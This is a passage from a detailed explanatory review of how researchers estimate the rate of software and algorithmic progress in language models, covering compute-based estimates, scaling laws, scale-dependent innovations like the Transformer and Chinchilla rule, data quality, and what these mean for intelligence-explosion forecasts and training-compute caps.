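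The range is wide partly because the method selects the models with the lowest compute figures, including any whose figures are too low by mistake. An early version of Scher's analysis gave 200x because of errors in the compute figures for a couple of models. A wasteful training run can also make the trend line start too high. A commenter suspected that xAI's Grok 3 and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B had done this, so Scher removed both. The weighted average fell from 57x to 44x but the median stayed at 16x, and the commenter withdrew the claim. Their forecasts were also similar. For the year to September 2026, Scher predicted a 20-fold fall in the compute needed for a score of 65, and the commenter predicted a 13-fold fall.

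Scher calls this quantity catch-up progress. Companies behind the leader know the goal is achievable, and they can train a smaller model on a larger one's answers (distillation). The leader has no better model to copy. The method is therefore better suited to predicting how soon other developers will match today's best models than to predicting how fast the best models will improve.

### Fitting capability to compute and time

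Statistical models use all the data at once. The best-known is by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, who studied 231 models from 2012 to 2023. They measured capability by loss, a model's average error when it predicts the next token of a text. Loss falls in a regular way as models and datasets grow, and the researchers added a time trend to this relationship:

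loss = u / (P × e^(g₁t))^p + w / (D × e^(g₂t))^q

P is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens and t is time in years. The exponents p and q describe how quickly loss falls as the model and dataset grow, and u and w are constants. Each year, better software has the same effect as multiplying the model's size by e^(g₁) and the dataset's size by e^(g₂). Training compute is proportional to P × D, so algorithmic efficiency grows at a rate of g₁ + g₂.

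The preferred version of the model gave a combined rate of 0.99 a year, which means efficiency doubles every 8.4 months. That is growth of 2.7x a year, which other researchers usually round to 3x. The preprint's 95% interval for the doubling time ran from 4.5 to 14.3 months. The version published at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, has a 90% interval of about 2 to 22 months, or growth of 1.5x to 64x a year.

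Ho and colleagues (2025) used the capability index instead of loss:

C = k ln T + b

Here k measures how much capability rises with training compute (T), and b is software quality. Comparing models of different sizes that a developer trained with the same methods and data gives an estimate of k. Three generations of Meta's Llama models gave an average k of 0.168. With that value, b rose by 0.297 a year among the leading models. The training compute needed to reach a given capability therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

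As a rough check, if software supplied about 0.30 of the 0.55 units the best models gained each year, compute supplied the other 0.25. At k = 0.168, that requires training compute to grow about 4.5x a year, which is close to Epoch AI's measured rate.

The weak point of the estimate is k, the estimated effect of compute on capability. Using k from each of the three Llama generations separately gave 5x, 4x and 20x. A low k raises the estimate in two ways, because it attributes more of the capability gain to software and also makes each unit of capability equivalent to more compute. Estimating k from all models together gave only 2.7x. That figure is probably too low, because the larger models also tended to have better software, and some of the software's effect is counted as an effect of compute. A simple regression of capability on both compute and release date gave 20x. The same dataset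 therefore supports 2.7x, 6x or 20x, depending on how the analyst estimates the effect of compute.

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* applies a similar calculation to time horizons. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker found that 1% more training compute lengthens the time horizon by about 0.45% in the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 model families. They divided the growth rate of time horizons by this elasticity to get the growth rate of effective compute, then subtracted the growth rate of training compute. The remainder, their estimate of software progress, was 3.5x a year (1.265 in natural logarithms), with a 95% interval from 1.9x to 37x. It includes some gains from post-training, in which developers teach a model to follow instructions and to reason after its initial training on text.

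Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, modelled scores on MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice exam, using training compute, release period and developer. Improvements shared across the field made compute 7.5 times as effective between the first period, centred on early 2023, and the last, centred on late 2024, an average of about 3.5x a year. The estimate for the middle period was already as high as for the last, so the shared progress was far from steady.

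### Comparing models trained with similar compute

An analyst can also hold training compute constant and measure how much capability has risen. In a February 2026 survey for Epoch AI, Ho compared two OpenAI models, GPT-3 (released in 2020) and gpt-oss-20b (released in August 2025). Both took about the same compute to train, but gpt-oss-20b does much better on MMLU, an older and easier version of MMLU-Pro.

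Ho then converted the difference in scores into compute, using the relationship between training compute and MMLU scores among OpenAI's GPT models. Ho left out reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. The relationship shows how much more compute an old-style model would have needed to match gpt-oss-20b. The two releases are about 5.2 years apart, so if the old-style model had needed 1,000 times as much compute, software would have improved by the 5.2th root of 1,000, or 3.8x, each year. Ho's result was roughly 2–5x a year, or a total gain of about 40-fold to 4,000-fold.

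Two problems bias this comparison in opposite directions. OpenAI's later GPT models had better software as well as more compute, which makes compute look more productive than it was and the software gain look smaller. But gpt-oss-20b is a reasoning model, so part of its advantage comes from using extra compute when answering, which makes the software gain look larger.

The long interval between the releases is a strength, because annualizing a difference over a short interval can give a misleading rate. For example, GPT-5 appeared about a month after xAI's Grok 4, with similar performance and roughly a fifth of the training compute. Compounding that fivefold reduction every month for a year would give a 5^12-fold reduction, or about 244 million-fold.

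Scher also compared two models from the same developer, Alibaba, this time with similar capability but different training compute. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out 7.5 months after Qwen2.5-72B, took about a tenth of the compute to train and scored higher, so software progress was at least 40x a year by this measure. The newer model costs more to use because it writes much longer answers. But longer reasoning can't explain the whole reduction in training compute, because the two models were about equally capable even before post-training.

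Comparing groups of models is less sensitive to the choice of example than comparing single pairs. Ho and colleagues (2025) grouped models with nearly equal training compute and found that capability typically rose by about 0.4 units a year. At k = 0.168, this is equivalent to using about 11x more compute, but the results for separate groups ranged from 0.1 to 1.6 units a year.

### The published rates

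| Estimate | Design | Software progress per year | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | Text-prediction loss fitted to model size, data and time, 2012–2023 | 2.7x | 1.5x–64x (90%) |
| *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (November 2025) | Growth of time horizons, minus growth of compute | 3.5x | 1.9x–37x (95%) |
| Ho and colleagues (2025), main result (December) | Capability index, with the effect of compute taken from Llama families | 6x | 1x–50x (95%, across families) |
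| Ho and colleagues (2025), all models | Capability index, with the effect of compute taken from all models | 2.7x | 1.1x–6.5x (95%) |
| Ho and colleagues (2025), regression | Capability index fitted to compute and date | 20x | 7x–40x (95%) |
| Ho and colleagues (2025), direct | Fixed capability | 10x | 2x–400x (full range) |
| Scher (2025) | Fixed capability | 16x median, 57x weighted | 2x–30,000x (full range) |
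| Scher, overall judgement | Own results and earlier research | 20x | 2x–200x (80%) |
| Mertens and colleagues (2026) | Exam scores fitted to compute, period and developer | About 3.5x, shared progress only | Not given |
| Epoch AI (February 2026) | GPT-3 compared with gpt-oss-20b | 2–5x | Not given |
| Epoch AI, Ho's overall judgement | All of the evidence to February 2026 | 10x | 2x–50x (80%) |

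The intervals are not directly comparable. A 95% interval from a regression covers sampling error but not the possibility that the equation is wrong. Scher and Ho tried to allow for that possibility in their overall judgements, which is partly why their intervals are so wide even at 80%.

Publications from later in 2026 mostly reuse these figures. *From AGI to ASI* (June 2026) uses 6x, and *The Closing Window* (August 2026) gives a range of 3x to 60x. In October, Tadepalli pooled four older estimates, including the 2.7x for language models, 2.5x for image recognition and 3.2x from the falling price of running AI models at a fixed level of performance. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed at a rate of perhaps 4x a year in 2025, according to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026).

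About 10x is a reasonable central figure for forecasting all software progress, including post-training. Results near 3x mostly come from studies that leave out post-training or count only progress that developers share, and the highest results measure catch-up.

### Why the estimates disagree

Training compute and software have improved together, which makes their effects hard to separate. If every developer quadrupled its compute and adopted better methods each year, no regression could separate the two effects, because any division between them would fit equally well. Real data include some small recent models and large old ones, which help, but there are few of them. Comparing models within a family such as Llama avoids the problem because their methods are the same. However, the main estimate in Ho and colleagues (2025) depends on only 12 such models.

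Missing compute figures make the sample smaller and less representative. Scher's analysis leaves out many leading models because nobody outside the companies knows their training compute well. One of them is o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. It probably reached Grok 3's level earlier and with less compute, so including it would probably have made the estimated fall at that level less steep.

Post-training is a larger gap. The 2024 study excluded it by design, and developers publish very little about how much compute it takes. Epoch AI estimates that, on some science and mathematics tests, the gain from the first reasoning models was equivalent to using about ten times as much training compute. Analysts will underestimate software progress if they leave out such gains, and overestimate it if they include them but ignore the compute used for post-training. Scher believes post-training took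 less than 10% as much compute as the initial training run for most of the models in the sample, though not for Grok 4.

Developers also tune models to do well on popular benchmarks, which can raise scores more than it raises general ability. Ho and colleagues (2025) tested for this by computing the index once from benchmarks that leading companies report and once from those they don't. Models scored only 0.12 units higher on the reported benchmarks, equal to less than three months of progress, and random divisions of the benchmarks often produced differences as large. The test can't detect tuning that raises scores on both kinds of benchmark. Ho guesses that tuning should make people slightly more sceptical of estimates of fast progress.

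All these methods also assume that new software saves the same proportion of compute in small and large training runs, which *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) disputes. They do not separate better algorithms from better data either.

### Differences in efficiency between developers

The 2024 study's equation gives every developer the same quality of software at any given date. But some developers have better methods than others, and a developer's methods may influence how much compute and data it uses. *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (Whitfill, 2025) shows that this can bias the estimate in either direction.

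The estimated rate of progress is the improvement from one more year divided by the improvement from more data. If the developers with the best methods also use the most data, their models do well for both reasons, but the regression attributes the whole advantage to data. This makes the denominator too large and the estimated rate too low. If developers with good methods use less data because they can lead the market without it, the estimated rate is too high.

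Whitfill simulated both cases with a true rate of 45% a year. A correlation of 0.5 between the quality of methods and the amount of data reduced the estimate to 16.5%, while a correlation of −0.5 raised it to 93%.

Experiments suggest that the 2024 estimate may be too high. When researchers train models of different sizes with identical methods, the exponent on data (q in the equation above) is about 0.37, whereas the 2024 study estimated about 0.04. Since q is in the denominator of the ratio, replacing 0.04 with 0.37 divides the logarithmic growth rate by about nine. Efficiency would then double about every six years instead of every 8.4 months, and would grow about 1.1x a year instead of 2.7x.

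Whitfill calls this a first-pass calculation, and the two exponents could differ for other reasons. Ho and colleagues (2024) attribute the gap to the sizes of the models in their data. A rate of 1.1x would also be hard to reconcile with later evidence. Over the 5.2 years between GPT-3 and gpt-oss-20b, it would have produced less than a twofold gain, whereas the gain in Ho's comparison was 40-fold or more. Post-training would have to explain nearly all of the difference. Still, the calculation is a good reason not to treat 3x as a safe lower limit. Whitfill recommends experiments that vary compute and algorithms independently, because the bias affects almost every estimate based on models that companies chose to build.

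Mertens and colleagues measured the differences between developers directly, using 809 models released from late 2022 to early 2025. Their equation is:

logit(score) = constant + 0.79 × log₁₀(training compute) + period effect + developer effect + remainder

The logit converts a percentage score to a scale with no upper limit. Dividing an effect by 0.79 and raising 10 to the result gives the equivalent multiple of compute. Microsoft's effect of 1.41, measured against a group of small developers, is therefore equivalent to using about 60 times as much compute. DeepSeek's effect is equivalent to using 2.3 times as much compute. Microsoft's figure may partly reflect its small Phi models, which were trained on text written by other AI models.

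Models from the same developer also differ greatly in efficiency. After allowing for compute, date and developer, the model at the 90th percentile of efficiency used its compute 41 times as effectively as the one at the 10th percentile. This variation helps explain why estimates based on a few record-setting models are so unstable. The compute needed to score 15% on MMLU-Pro fell 50-fold over the period among the major developers, and 8,000-fold when the researchers included small developers.

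At the top of the ranking, the researchers credit 80–90% of performance to compute. They compared Llama 2 70B with GPT-4.5, the best models of the first and last periods, and measured the improvement on the logit scale. More compute added 2.9, shared progress 0.7 and the developer effect 0.3. GPT-4.5 did worse than the equation predicts, so a remainder of −1.3 brings the total improvement to about 2.5.

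The compute figure behind this result is doubtful. It comes from a website's estimate that GPT-4.5 took 4×10^27 FLOP to train, eight times as much as the largest training run known to Epoch AI. If the true figure was no more than 5×10^26, compute contributed at most 2.2, and more than half of the negative remainder disappears. Compute would still be the largest contributor, and it remained so when the researchers excluded all models with figures from that website. But the equation counts only steady differences between developers and improvements common to all of them. A company's own later breakthroughs end up in the remainder, and the study leaves out reasoning models. Its results therefore understate the contribution of software to recent progress.

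### Shapley attribution

Measuring the rate of progress is not enough to divide the credit among the inputs, because each input's share can depend on which grows first. Taking logarithms solves this problem when the inputs multiply, but not for loss or exam scores, which respond to each input in a more complicated way. To deal with this, Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, used Shapley values, a method from game theory that divides a joint gain by averaging each input's contribution over every possible order.

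In the first section's example, where compute grows 4x and software 3x, compute adds 3 or 9 to effective compute depending on the order, and software adds 2 or 8. Shapley values average over the two orders, which gives 6 for compute and 5 for software. The shares are 55% and 45%, close to the 56% and 44% from logarithms. The two methods give different answers when growth is large. If both inputs grow a thousandfold or more, nearly all of the gain depends on having both, and Shapley values divide it almost equally whichever grew more. Shapley values remove the effect of order, but the result still depends on the units used to measure the total.

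Ho and colleagues (2024) applied the method to four inputs, which have 24 possible orders: larger models, more data, and more efficient use of parameters and of data. They used their fitted equation to calculate how much each input improved text prediction between pairs of models. Larger models and more data accounted for 59% of the gain from a basic neural network of 2012 to an improved one of 2016, and better software, meaning the two efficiency inputs, accounted for 41%. Software accounted for only 7% of the gain from an early 2018 transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, to GPT-3. Its share was between about 5% and 40% across all the pairs.

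The same study estimated that compute grew about a million-fold between 2014 and 2023 and that software progress was equivalent to another 22,000-fold increase. On a logarithmic scale, software accounts for 42% of the combined growth, a higher share than in any of the pairs. The Shapley figures describe particular models, and developers of the later ones had increased compute unusually fast. A forecaster who took 7% as software's general share would therefore underestimate it badly.

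Estimates of software's share of AI progress are higher for more recent progress. *Recent and forecasted rates of software and hardware*, an undated forecasting note, lists 35% from Epoch AI's website and about 50% from Ho, who added an allowance for post-training. The note's own estimate is 55%. Ho's later estimate of 10x software progress a year would raise the share to 59% if training compute grows 5x a year.

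Mertens and colleagues instead use Shapley values to explain why scores differ between models. Compute accounts for 32% of the variation in scores across their 809 models, and shared software progress for between 3% and 10%, depending on the sample. These percentages are not shares of progress over time. Most of the models were released within about two years of each other, but their training compute varied more than a thousandfold, so release date could explain only a little of the variation even if software was improving quickly.

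## When algorithms pay off only with more compute

The estimates in the previous section assume that an innovation saves the same proportion of training compute at every scale. A method that cuts compute by two-thirds in a small experiment would then also cut it by two-thirds in a frontier run a billion times larger.

Such an innovation shifts the line left on a chart of capability against the logarithm of training compute, without changing its slope. Ho and colleagues (2025) use the equation C = k ln T + b for their main estimate, in which better software raises b but not k.

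An innovation can also make the line steeper, so that the old and new lines move further apart as compute grows. Such a scale-dependent innovation might reduce the compute needed by a factor of 2 in a small run and by a factor of 1,000 in a large one. An innovation can also become less useful as compute grows. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites a paper which claims that filtering training data helps in small runs but is best avoided in very large ones.

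Ho suspects that scale-dependent innovations explain part of the measured progress. At Ho's central rate of 10x a year, software would have become about a million times as efficient in the almost six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3. In the February 2026 survey for Epoch AI, Ho finds this hard to believe because the two models have fairly similar designs. Better data could explain some of the gain. Developers also used far more compute by the end of the period, so any scale-dependent innovation would have saved them more.

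### Testing innovations at different scales

Hans Gundlach and colleagues provide the most direct evidence in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, released in November 2025 and revised a year later. They wanted to explain the 22,000-fold efficiency gain that the 2024 study of language models estimated for 2012 to 2023.

They began with a small Transformer of 3.6 million parameters. They replaced one modern component at a time with an older one and measured how much more compute the model then needed to reach the same loss. Most components made little difference. A newer way of representing word order saved 1.44x, a newer activation function saved 1.17x, and the choice of learning-rate schedule changed the result by less than 5%. Moving and simplifying the step that keeps the network's internal values in a stable range saved nearly 2x, one of the larger effects.

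The savings also overlapped. Multiplying the separate results for four changes made since the 2017 Transformer gives 3.55x, but making all four together saved only 1.33x. The researchers compare the separate tests to putting a Model T engine in a modern car. The car may run worse than the original Model T because its parts don't fit together, so the test exaggerates the value of the modern engine.

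The whole move to a modern Transformer from an LSTM (long short-term memory network), the leading design for language models before 2017, saved about 6.3x at this scale. The researchers then added estimates from other studies for three things they had not tested:

- 2x for mixture-of-experts designs, which use only part of the network for each token
- 3x for better datasets
- 1.6x for better ways of dividing text into tokens

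The total was about 60x, which left a factor of more than 350 unexplained.

To find out whether the savings grow with scale, Gundlach and colleagues trained three designs at a range of sizes: an LSTM, a modern Transformer and a "retro" Transformer without the four changes. The LSTMs had 1.6 to 11.2 million parameters and the Transformers 1.6 to 29 million. They trained all the models on the same collection of web text and tuned the learning rate separately for each design. The training runs used between 10^13 and 10^18 FLOP, with all LSTM runs below 10^17.

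The modern Transformer's compute saving over the LSTM grew from 6.3x at about 10^15 FLOP to 26x at about 3×10^16 FLOP. The saving rose about fourfold as compute rose thirtyfold, so it grew roughly as compute^0.42. If that relationship continued to 10^23 FLOP, the saving would be about 14,000x. The modern and retro Transformers, by contrast, improved with compute at almost the same rate, so the four changes between them saved about the same factor at every scale tested.

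The researchers identified another scale-dependent innovation by calculation, without training models. In 2020, a team at OpenAI led by Jared Kaplan recommended that developers with more compute should mainly build larger models and increase the training text more slowly. DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla study found that both should grow in equal proportion, so developers with 100 times the compute should use ten times the parameters and ten times the text. Kaplan's rule wastes little compute near the scales on which his team based it, but more in larger runs. Switching to the Chinchilla rule reduces the compute needed by 3.7x at 1.3×10^22 FLOP, the level the researchers use for 2023, and by nearly 10x at their level for 2025.

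Together, these results give a total gain of 21,400x from 2017 to 2025 at about 10^23 FLOP. Moving from LSTMs to Transformers scaled by Kaplan's rule contributed 846x, the Chinchilla rule nearly 10x, and everything else about 2.5x. On a log scale, the first two innovations, which both depend on scale, account for 91% of the gain.

The revised version gives lower figures. The Transformer's advantage grows from 7.9x to 29x within the experiments, and the total gain at 2023 compute is 3,360x instead of 6,930x, or about 2.1x a year over the eleven years from 2012. Under different assumptions, the total ranges from 485x to 35,860x, or 1.8x to 2.6x a year. The two innovations still account for 88% of the gain on a log scale, so the evidence that they dominate is stronger than the evidence for the size of the total.

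An earlier study, *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025), reached a similar conclusion by testing innovations on a reduced version of GPT-2 with about 165 million parameters. Three innovations already used in models of all sizes together cut the compute needed by 3.5x. Changes to the attention mechanism, which lets a Transformer relate each word to the others, had no benefit or made the small model slightly worse. Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, explains that the team combined these tests with a review of published results, according to which the Transformer itself saves 10–50x at large scale. The team didn't repeat its own tests on larger models, so its evidence that these innovations help at large scale comes from other people's work.

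### Limits of the experiments

The largest figures from Gundlach and colleagues come from extending lines fitted to small runs by five orders of magnitude, or six for the LSTM, so small errors in slope have large effects. If the saving grew as T^0.3 instead of T^0.42, the estimate at 10^23 FLOP would fall from 14,000x to about 1,600x. Epoch AI points out that the degree of scale dependence might itself change with scale.

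The extrapolation can be checked at the compute levels of 2017, when the Transformer appeared. At those levels, the revised curves give a saving of about 77x, compared with 60x in the 2024 study. This rough agreement is reassuring for 2017, but the frontier runs of 2023 were far larger, and nobody has trained a competitive LSTM at that scale.

The LSTM might also have done better with different settings. Removing dropout, a technique that discourages memorisation, lowered one LSTM's loss from 6.5 to 5.9. Researchers have spent years finding the best settings for large Transformers but have published very little on scaling LSTMs. Better LSTM settings could reduce the measured gap or change how quickly it grows.

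The experiments did not vary the training data or include post-training. They also treated the gain from mixture-of-experts designs as a fixed 2x. Forethought's notes cite two later studies in which that gain grows with compute, reaching 7x at 10^22 FLOP in one and 20x at 10^20 FLOP in the other. If either study is right, the experiments understate how much of past progress depended on scale.

### The choice of reference model

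When savings depend on scale, the measured rate of progress depends on which older method is used for comparison. Suppose a company trains the same kind of mixture-of-experts Transformer every year, each time with 4.2 times as much compute, and discovers nothing new. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that its algorithmic efficiency grows by 63% a year compared with an LSTM, because the LSTM falls further behind at each larger scale. But its efficiency doesn't grow at all compared with an ordinary Transformer, because its advantage there is assumed to be fixed at 2x.

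Both rates are correct, but they measure different things. The 63% is how much more compute someone would need each year to match the company's models with an LSTM. It doesn't measure how much the company's methods improved during the year, which a forecaster needs to know to estimate the returns to research.

The scale chosen for the comparison matters just as much. Forethought's notes use the first version's figures to compare progress from 2017 to 2025 along the actual path of compute with progress at a fixed 10^18 FLOP. The gain is 21,400x (3.5x a year) on the actual path but only 155x (1.9x a year) at the fixed scale, so the logarithmic growth rate at fixed compute is about half as high. Almost all of the 155x comes from replacing the LSTM with the Transformer, so the rate at that scale has been much lower since the switch.

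A published rate of software progress is therefore incomplete without the reference method and level of compute behind it. Since 2012, the same discoveries may have made training thousands of times more efficient for a company at the frontier, but less than a hundred times more efficient for a university group limited to small runs.

### An extreme case

Cunningham and colleagues use a deliberately extreme model to show how this could mislead a forecaster. The conventional formula for capability is C = A × T. Their alternative is

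C = min(A, T) × T

where min(A, T) means the smaller of the two. Here A stands for the quality of the algorithms that researchers have discovered, and all the units are arbitrary. Better algorithms raise capability only until A reaches T. Beyond that point, the training run is too small to make use of them.

| Situation | A | T | C = A × T | C = min(A, T) × T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 50 | 100 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
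| Algorithms become twice as good | 100 | 100 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Algorithms become ten times better again | 1,000 | 100 | 100,000 | 10,000 |
| Compute then doubles | 1,000 | 200 | 200,000 | 40,000 |

The first doubling of A has the same effect under both formulas. The tenfold improvement that follows adds nothing in the extreme model, because capability has reached its ceiling of T², or 10,000. When compute doubles, the ceiling rises to 40,000 and capability quadruples immediately, because the necessary algorithms already exist.

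An analyst using the conventional formula would misread that last step. Dividing capability by training compute gives an apparent efficiency of 100 before the change and 200 after it. The analyst would conclude that software efficiency had doubled and accounted for half of the progress on a log scale, although nobody had discovered anything. If the company had also hired researchers that year, the analyst might credit them with the gain.

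The extreme model also breaks the feedback loop between better algorithms and more capable AI. Once A exceeds T, a 1% rise in A has no effect on capability, while a 1% rise in T raises it by 2%. Cunningham and colleagues estimate the loop's strength using the measured effect of training compute for both A and T, and they acknowledge that scale-dependent innovations would undermine this approach.

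The Transformer saved compute even in the smallest runs, and its advantage grew gradually with scale, so the experiments don't support such a strict limit. Real innovations probably fall between the two formulas, so better algorithms would still help at fixed compute, but by less than the historical trend suggests.

### Consequences for forecasts

Forecasters often estimate the returns to research, r, by dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. Any efficiency gain that came from larger training runs inflates this estimate. In its survey, Epoch AI found no model of a software intelligence explosion that explicitly treats growth in training compute as a source of software progress. These models may therefore overstate the progress researchers would make if training compute stopped growing.

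Davidson, who co-wrote Forethought's model of such an explosion, accepts that the error could be large. In Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), he writes that algorithmic progress might be half as fast with training compute held constant. That would halve r, which he thinks "could very plausibly block a software intelligence explosion". In the earlier example for Forethought's model, r would fall from 1.2 to 0.6, so each doubling of efficiency would take longer than the last from the start. The jump in research labour when AI takes over would still multiply the pace of progress by 7.7, but from a starting pace half as fast.

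Several estimates of r assume that software improves 3x a year, but Ho now thinks the rate is about 10x. On a log scale that is 2.1 times as fast, which would roughly double r, offsetting Davidson's halving. This is only a rough guide, because the 10x includes gains from data and post-training, and nobody has measured how strongly those gains depend on scale. Ho concludes that an explosion is less likely than it seemed, though still possible.

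Scale dependence also makes the past a weaker guide to the future. Forethought's notes suggest that each new level of compute may make methods useful that were useless at lower levels. An intelligence explosion that began when training runs had reached 10^32 FLOP might therefore involve many improvements that are unavailable at 10^27. So someone could accept all the experimental evidence and still consider an explosion more likely if it happened after further growth in compute.

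Limits on the size of training runs would stay effective for longer if innovations depend on scale. One proposed international agreement would cap runs at 10^24 FLOP. If efficiency at that scale triples every year, after five years a run at the cap would match a run of 2.4×10^26 FLOP with the original software. If efficiency grows half as fast on a log scale, or about 1.7x a year, it would match a run of only 1.6×10^25 FLOP. The proposal also recommends restricting algorithmic research, and this slower growth would weaken the case for doing so. But governments that restricted only research and let compute grow would probably have less success, because scale-dependent improvements become easier to notice as runs get larger.

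### Would researchers adapt to fixed compute?

Past innovations may have depended on scale because companies were looking for methods suited to ever larger training runs. Cunningham and colleagues point out that companies had little reason to look for algorithms that needed far more compute than they had, and couldn't have tested them anyway. If compute stopped growing, researchers might focus on getting more from small runs, as academic groups already do to some extent. Economists call this directed technical change. If this effect is strong enough, AI researchers with a fixed stock of chips could still make rapid progress, and extrapolating from the historical record would underestimate it.

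DeepSeek is a partial example. US export controls limited its access to advanced chips, and it trained DeepSeek-V3 in 2.8 million GPU-hours, whereas Meta had used 30.8 million on more powerful chips for Llama 3.1 405B. DeepSeek may well have economised partly because chips were scarce. However, Josephson notes that DeepSeek's most valuable methods work best at scale, and 2.8 million GPU-hours is still a very large run. The case shows that a company can manage with less compute than its rivals, which is easier than continuing to improve when its own compute stops growing.

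There is also reason to doubt that a change of direction would achieve much. A method that cuts costs threefold at every scale is valuable to any developer, even one whose compute is growing quickly, so companies already had a strong incentive to find such methods. Ho similarly asks why researchers haven't already found large savings of this kind if they are easy to find. AI systems might find savings that people missed, but there is no direct evidence yet of how much they could find on a fixed budget.

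Researchers might also struggle to recognise a scale-dependent innovation without large experiments, since it can look useless in small ones. Davidson has argued that researchers can extrapolate from smaller runs. Josephson replies that a "small" experiment at a leading company may now use hundreds of advanced chips, far more than most outside researchers can afford.

Recent progress is another reason not to attribute everything to scale. Ho observed in February 2026 that capabilities had risen over the previous year even though training compute had grown little. Ho thinks better data is a more likely explanation than scale-dependent algorithms. In the extreme model, capability can rise at constant compute only while A is below T, so existing training runs must still have had room for better software.

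Earlier growth in compute may have created that room. Reasoning models learn partly by reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for correct answers. If a model almost never finds a correct answer, developers have almost nothing to reward. Forethought's notes cite evidence that small models trained this way stop improving at a much lower level than large ones. Reinforcement learning could therefore raise capabilities quickly in a year when training compute is flat, but still depend on the scale that developers had already reached.

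## Separating better data from better algorithms

Ho's two explanations for fast software progress are scale and better data. Gains from data may be harder to repeat than gains from algorithms, because good data often comes from a limited stock of human writing, from paid experts, or from an existing AI model.

### Where data enters the equations

Takeoff modellers mostly leave data out because other terms stand in for it. They assume that the quantity of data rises with training compute, and they include its quality in algorithmic efficiency, A. The Chinchilla scaling law, which Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, fitted to more than 400 models, makes both steps visible:

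loss = c + u/P^p + w/D^q

As before, P is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The constant c is the error that even a perfect model would make, because text is partly unpredictable. The next term is the error from having too small a model, and the last is the error from having too little data. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, found mistakes in the original fit and re-estimated it:

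loss = 1.817 + 482/P^0.348 + 2,085/D^0.366

For Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, the model-size term is 0.081 and the data term is 0.075. Adding these to the constant term gives a predicted loss of about 1.974.

Data quantity is D, the number of training tokens. Under the Chinchilla rule from the previous section, D grows with the square root of training compute, so if compute grows 5x a year, D grows 2.2x. A takeoff model that tracks training compute therefore already includes data quantity, as long as developers can find enough text.

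*Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) points out that the Chinchilla law applies to text that a model sees only once, and each repetition adds less. The law also implies that extra text lowers the loss by the same amount for a small model as for a large one, but in the experiments of *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026), a small dataset held larger models back more. A shortage of text would therefore hold back frontier models most, and those are the models for which forecasters most need an accurate scaling law.

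Quality has no term in the law. Subramanyam, Chen and Grossman (2025), in *Scaling Laws Revisited*, add one by replacing D with effective data:

effective data = D × g(Q)

Q is a quality score between 0 and 1, and g(Q) increases with Q. The idea was tested by adding different amounts of noise to the training text of translation and language models.

Suppose a developer cleans Chinchilla's training text so well that each token is worth two of the original ones. The data term falls from 0.075 to 0.058 and the loss falls to 1.957, with no extra training compute. Reaching that loss with the old text would take about 1.9x as much compute. An analyst who doesn't measure data quality will therefore record a 1.9x gain in algorithmic efficiency, even though only the data changed.

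Recent models still don't treat data as a separate factor. Fogelson and colleagues use a single growth factor for algorithmic and data progress, and *GATE* lists data requirements as future work. When Lifland published the *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), he added about a year and a half to its median forecast by hand, partly to allow for data shortages.

### Quantity, quality and coverage

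In Forethought's September 2026 essay on data, Davidson distinguishes three ways in which a dataset can fall short:

- **Quantity:** the developer needs more data of a kind it already has, such as more encyclopaedia articles.
- **Quality:** the data covers the right skills but doesn't demonstrate them well enough. Expert solutions to hard mathematics problems would help, and so would removing bad examples.
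- **Coverage:** the data lacks some skills altogether. For example, it may include finished financial models but no record of how anyone built them.

For the student preparing for an exam, these correspond to more past papers, past papers with model answers, and papers on a topic the textbooks don't cover.

Coverage is hard to capture in the formula for effective data, because a developer can't always make up for missing material with more compute. In *Advancement or Acceleration?*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied whether choosing data more carefully raises the best performance a model can reach or only gets it there sooner. In their theory and experiments, careful selection raised the limit only when the original data differed from what the test required. Otherwise, its advantage shrank as training continued.

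In one experiment, the training data already matched the test, which covered seven kinds of text. Training on equal shares of each kind gave an average perplexity (a measure of prediction error) of 19.71. Five methods that chose the shares in more elaborate ways gave between 19.66 and 20.17, so none was clearly better.

This complicates any estimate of A. If better data only speeds up learning, the compute it saves depends on the length of the training run. If better data raises the limit, a model trained on the old data can't reach the highest scores with any amount of compute, so the "compute saved" at those scores is infinite.

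### Millidge's thesis

According to Epoch AI's Ho, the best argument for the importance of data comes from *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), by the AI researcher Beren Millidge. Millidge's main example is Alibaba's Qwen3 (2025), which performs far better than Meta's Llama 2 (2023) despite having an almost identical design and training setup. Llama 2 learned mostly from lightly filtered web pages, while Qwen3's training data includes large amounts of AI-written mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions, close to the tasks in popular benchmarks. Millidge also cites Microsoft's small Phi models, which improved greatly without growing much, and the roughly $1 billion that Scale AI and Surge AI were each earning, mostly from preparing data for AI companies.

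The Qwen3 comparison is suggestive, but it doesn't isolate data quality because Qwen3's dataset is also larger, and a decomposition should count the extra tokens as training compute. The spending figures show that companies value data, but they don't measure how much capability the money bought. Davidson adds that data vendors' revenues overstate what goes into frontier training, since they include the vendors' margins and sales to other customers. Millidge admits that the essay rests more on experience than on detailed evidence, and accepts that reinforcement learning on checkable answers was a major algorithmic advance.

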